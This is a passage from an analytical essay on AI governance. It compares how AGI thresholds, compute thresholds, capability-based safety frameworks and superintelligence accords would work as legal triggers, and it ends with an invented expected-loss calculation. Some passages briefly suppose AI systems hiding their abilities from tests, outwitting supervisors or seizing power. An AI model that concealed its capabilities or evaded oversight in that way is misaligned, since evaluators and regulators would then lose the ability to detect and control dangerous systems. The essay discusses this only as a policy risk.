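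Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. The companies then gave the final decision to an independent panel, and six months later they removed AGI from the deal. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October with those that Microsoft announced in April.

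| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it, then a panel verifies it | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |

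In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft still said in a joint statement that their definition of AGI and process for recognising it were unchanged. Under the April wording, payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Decoder also reported that the clause had been removed. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

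Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this can reward delay, vagueness about what a model can do, and changing definitions, even when the technology stays the same. Under the October terms, OpenAI would keep more of its revenue once the panel verified AGI, while Microsoft benefited from each month of delay. A law that imposed heavy duties once a model counted as AGI would similarly give companies a reason to call their models something else.

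People can also gain from claiming AGI early. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its variants had already achieved a form of AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ability test.

For these two companies, AGI became strategically obsolete because they rewrote their plans so that its arrival would no longer change what either owed the other. Exame also mentions ordinary business reasons: OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers and prepare for a stock market listing. But a fixed date suits two companies sharing revenue because it works whether AGI comes early, late or never. It would be a poor trigger for a safety rule, since a dangerous model could appear before 2030.

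### Generality and computation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models whether or not anyone has built AGI. It defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Current language models clearly qualify, regardless of how their abilities compare with people's. Since August 2025, developers who put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data.

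Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Separate duties cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reported.

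Sarma and colleagues explain that compute thresholds are appealing because computation is fairly easy to observe and to write into a rule, but that it doesn't determine what a model can do. Companies may also design models to stay just under a threshold, and outsiders often can't check the compute figures that companies report.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold over time. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train in 2024 could be matched with about 10²⁴ in 2026 and less than 4 × 10²³ in 2027. The newest large models will still be above the threshold, but smaller models with the abilities that first worried regulators will fall below it. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation used to run a model, so it treats one copy and 10,000 cooperating copies the same way.

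If AGI had no clear starting point, the Act would work much as it does now, because it doesn't require anyone to decide when AI has reached human level. It would probably also cover a jump straight to superintelligence by a large, general model, once the developer put that model on the market. The Act does not apply to research and testing before then, so SSI could keep a superintelligence inside the company without any obligations under these rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar gap. Its fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company that sells nothing until it has built superintelligence could avoid them until then.

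Byrnes's brain-like AI would be even harder to catch. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Byrnes guesses that the new system would need only a thousandth of that, or about 2 × 10²², which is one five-hundredth of the threshold. The Commission could in principle add the system to the list, but someone would have to notice it first.

The Act covers some models that could have decisive effects before AGI, such as Astra, whose hacking ability comes with broad ability in other fields. But a biological design tool isn't general, and the Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, so a dangerous tool of this kind could escape all the duties for general-purpose models.

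### Aguirre's case for generality

If narrow systems can be dangerous, it may seem pointless for a law to mention generality at all. The best case for keeping it comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, finds "human-level AI" too vague, because it leaves open which humans and which abilities it refers to. He prefers to define AGI by combining three properties that happen to share its initials:

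- autonomy, or how independently a system acts;
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle and adapt to;
- intelligence, or how competent it is at mental work.

A full AGI matches or exceeds the most capable people in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre argues that this combination makes people so effective and so different from existing software, and that it would let machines replace people entirely. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage, because it does only one kind of thing, waits for instructions, or isn't clever enough to outwit its supervisors.

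The ratings below are illustrative and not Aguirre's own.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Medium |
| Model that answers any question but takes no action | Low | High | High |
| Agent that runs a laboratory for a month unsupervised | High | High | High |

Only the last system has all three properties. Aguirre wants its developer to face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour that legally protects them from that liability. He would also require extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone develops or deploys the most dangerous systems. Governments would cap the computation that companies use to train AI and to run it, partly through security features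 built into the chips. He aims to steer companies towards what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable without having all three properties.

The strongest reason to include generality is that nobody can list every danger in advance. A regulator may test for hacking and biological weapons, but an autonomous system that can learn almost anything might do harm in a field nobody thought to test. Restricting the combination covers those unknown dangers. Drexler expected people to prefer bounded tools anyway, whereas Aguirre would make the alternative expensive.

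Liability also partly avoids the problem of recognising AGI. A court would have to decide whether one system that had already done damage had the three properties, not whether the world had entered a new stage. But liability can't deter a company from risking harm far greater than the company is worth. A firm that causes harm worth ten times its own value can pay for at most a tenth of it, and if an AI seizes power, there may be no court to sue in.

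Aguirre's three properties are also matters of degree, and autonomy is easy to add. A customer can connect a question-answering model to software that lets it act, which moves the system from the third row of the table to the fourth without the developer's involvement. The law would then have to specify whether the customer or the developer is liable.

His proposal would hold up well if AGI were skipped, because a general, autonomous superintelligence falls inside the restricted area whatever came before it. Caps on the computing power used to run AI would also limit groups of agents, which training thresholds miss, though they might not stop Byrnes's cheap brain-like system. If the line marking AGI were blurred, companies would argue over ratings of "high" and "medium", but the computing caps would still apply. If AI had decisive effects before AGI, the proposal would depend on the general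 caps and on lighter rules for less powerful systems. The special liability would not cover a program that was excellent at hacking but could do nothing else.

### Safety rules for single abilities

The leading AI companies' safety rules would apply to that hacking program. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require stronger protections when a model acquires a specific dangerous ability, not when it becomes generally intelligent. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's sets what it calls critical capability levels in similar fields. Anthropic's policy includes the threshold for faster AI research that METR examined.

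These rules are the only ones discussed so far that have clearly changed how a company handled a leading model. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its Critical rating for hacking, without deciding whether it was AGI, so a rule like this can work even if the AGI stage is blurred. It can also cover effects that come before AGI, if someone has written a threshold for them.

That condition matters because companies disagree about what belongs on the list. Sarma and colleagues say AI short of AGI could pose significant risks in persuasion, as well as in hacking and biology. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's main categories in 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework the same year. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which no test of a single model could detect.

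If AI development skipped AGI, rules tied to capabilities would work only if testing kept up with progress. A company that tests a model every three months could miss a system that went from unimpressive to superintelligent in a week, as Byrnes thinks possible. If progress were slower, a company's models would probably cross several thresholds on the way to superintelligence.

The companies also write these rules themselves and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Everyone might still learn from the thresholds that a model had become dangerous, but the company could respond less strictly than it had promised.

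### Rules that name superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

Such a ban wouldn't depend on AGI arriving first, and it would be easy to apply to a company as open about its goal as SSI. But a ban on development has to apply before superintelligence exists, so officials would need an earlier sign, such as a company's stated aim, the size of its training run or its progress in automating research. Unless the law specified one of these, a company could continue development if it stopped using the word "superintelligence". The statement leaves legislators to specify the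 signs, and it isn't meant to deal with harms from weaker systems.

The American government uses the word very differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it describes four layers of oversight:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models don't break into other systems.
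2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

None of these steps depends on AGI or superintelligence arriving first. The companies committed to controls on the models they are developing now, so the accord could work even if AI skips AGI, passes through it without a clear threshold, or has decisive effects before reaching it. Its weakness is enforcement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Microsoft's chief executive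 attended but did not sign, and SSI was not among the six companies whose leaders signed.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so an agency's ordinary chatbot may now be "super intelligence" in official language. He also asked for a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. Until a definition separates routine chatbots from systems far more capable than people, Congress can't use the American term to trigger a ban without also prohibiting products that millions of people already use.

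In September 2026 the United States and China announced talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The channel could be useful whether or not AGI comes before superintelligence, because an incident like the Hugging Face attack can happen at any level of general ability. The governments would still have to agree on which incidents to report and how much to reveal about models that each regards as a source of national power.

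The recent calls to slow AI development aren't tied to reaching AGI either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

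OpenAI began its version of embedded assessments in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Evaluators inside a company can notice a change before anyone has agreed what to call it. This could help people recognise a dangerous system sooner and give those outside the company some warning, even if the company skipped a public AGI stage. But the evaluators are there at the company's invitation and have no power to stop a training run if they find a problem.

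### Advice that changes with the definition

AGI plays little part in most of these rules, but people who advise governments still find it hard to plan without some idea of when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. The review gives no figures, so it isn't clear which recommendations changed or by how much.

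The result supports both sides of the argument. If two officials give different advice because one takes "AGI" to mean a system that can do most jobs and the other takes it to mean one that can automate AI research, a law that uses only the term "AGI" will leave the decision to whoever interprets it. But lead time also changed the participants' advice, so forecasts were not strategically obsolete for them. They seem to have needed a forecast that specified what would happen and how soon.

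In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to use, was 2116. If the medians were right, a law tied to the second definition would take effect 69 years after a law tied to the first.

Sarma and colleagues suggest separating three events: a system with some ability first exists, people start using it widely, and society measurably changes. Different policies can then be tied to different events. Security measures need to be tied to the first, because a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. Policies on jobs can be tied to the third, since governments can watch employment and wages. Investment in innovation should continue whatever the forecast. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic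 whom Fletcher and Khan cite, has proposed a test that would suit policies on jobs. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. That threshold could be a reasonable trigger for income support, but it would come far too late for measures against hacking.

Concrete triggers need definitions too. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider their plans once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic was about halfway to the trigger if only work that AI leads counts as substantially automated, but had already passed it if close collaboration also counts. Officials can settle this question by choosing a level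 on an existing scale, which they can't yet do for AGI.

The decision-point premise is wrong as a general claim about policy. Microsoft and OpenAI removed their AGI trigger, OpenAI's new principles omit its promise to stop competing, and the main current laws and safety rules depend on other things. A defender can reply that these rules deal with today's models, and that the largest choices, such as whether to let machines replace people altogether, still lie ahead. Aguirre's proposal shows how a law could make one of those choices depend on something like AGI. But even he wants governments to begin immediately with liability and oversight of computation, before a system with all three properties exists.

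### An invented example

Whether an AGI trigger or a capability trigger is better depends on how often each fails. Suppose a government wants to prevent a disaster that would do 100 units of harm and has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts. Let *b* be the probability that the disaster happens by a route that precedes AGI, such as a system that is superb at hacking and poor at much else. If *b* is 0.3, there is a 30% chance of disaster before AGI and a 50% chance of one by a later route. Suppose also, for simplicity, that acting in time always prevents the disaster.

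A law that takes effect at AGI can't prevent harm that comes earlier. If it works perfectly from then on, its expected loss is

100*b*

A capability trigger takes effect when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability. Suppose it misses 20% of cases, whether they come before or after AGI, and that its false alarms, which delay harmless models, cost 5. Its expected loss is

0.2 × 0.8 × 100 + 5 = 21

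The capability trigger is therefore better only if *b* is more than 0.21. If dangerous narrow systems are unlikely, a perfect AGI trigger is better because it avoids the missed cases and false alarms.

But people may not recognise AGI in time. If they do so only half the time, the AGI trigger also fails to prevent half of the later harm:

100*b* + 0.5 × (80 − 100*b*) = 40 + 50*b*

| *b* | AGI trigger that always works | AGI recognised half the time | Capability trigger |
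|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 45 | 21 |
| 0.21 | 21 | 50.5 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 21 |

With these numbers, the capability trigger is now better for every value of *b*, including zero, so even someone certain that nothing decisive will happen before AGI should prefer it. To match it when *b* is zero, an AGI trigger would have to work about 74% of the time.

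The numbers are invented, and worse tests would change the result. If models learned to hide their abilities and the capability trigger missed 60% of cases, its loss would rise to 53. The half-reliable AGI trigger would then be better for any *b* below 0.26.

A government can also use both triggers. If their failures are independent, both miss only 10% of the harm that comes after AGI, and the expected loss is

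20*b* + 0.1 × (80 − 100*b*) + 5 = 13 + 10*b*

When *b* is 0.2, that comes to 15, compared with 21 for the capability trigger alone. Even an unreliable AGI trigger is then worth adding as a backup, as long as its false alarms add less than 6 to the total. Staying under that limit may be hard, since a government that accepted Musk's claim about GPT-4 would have set off the AGI trigger in 2023.
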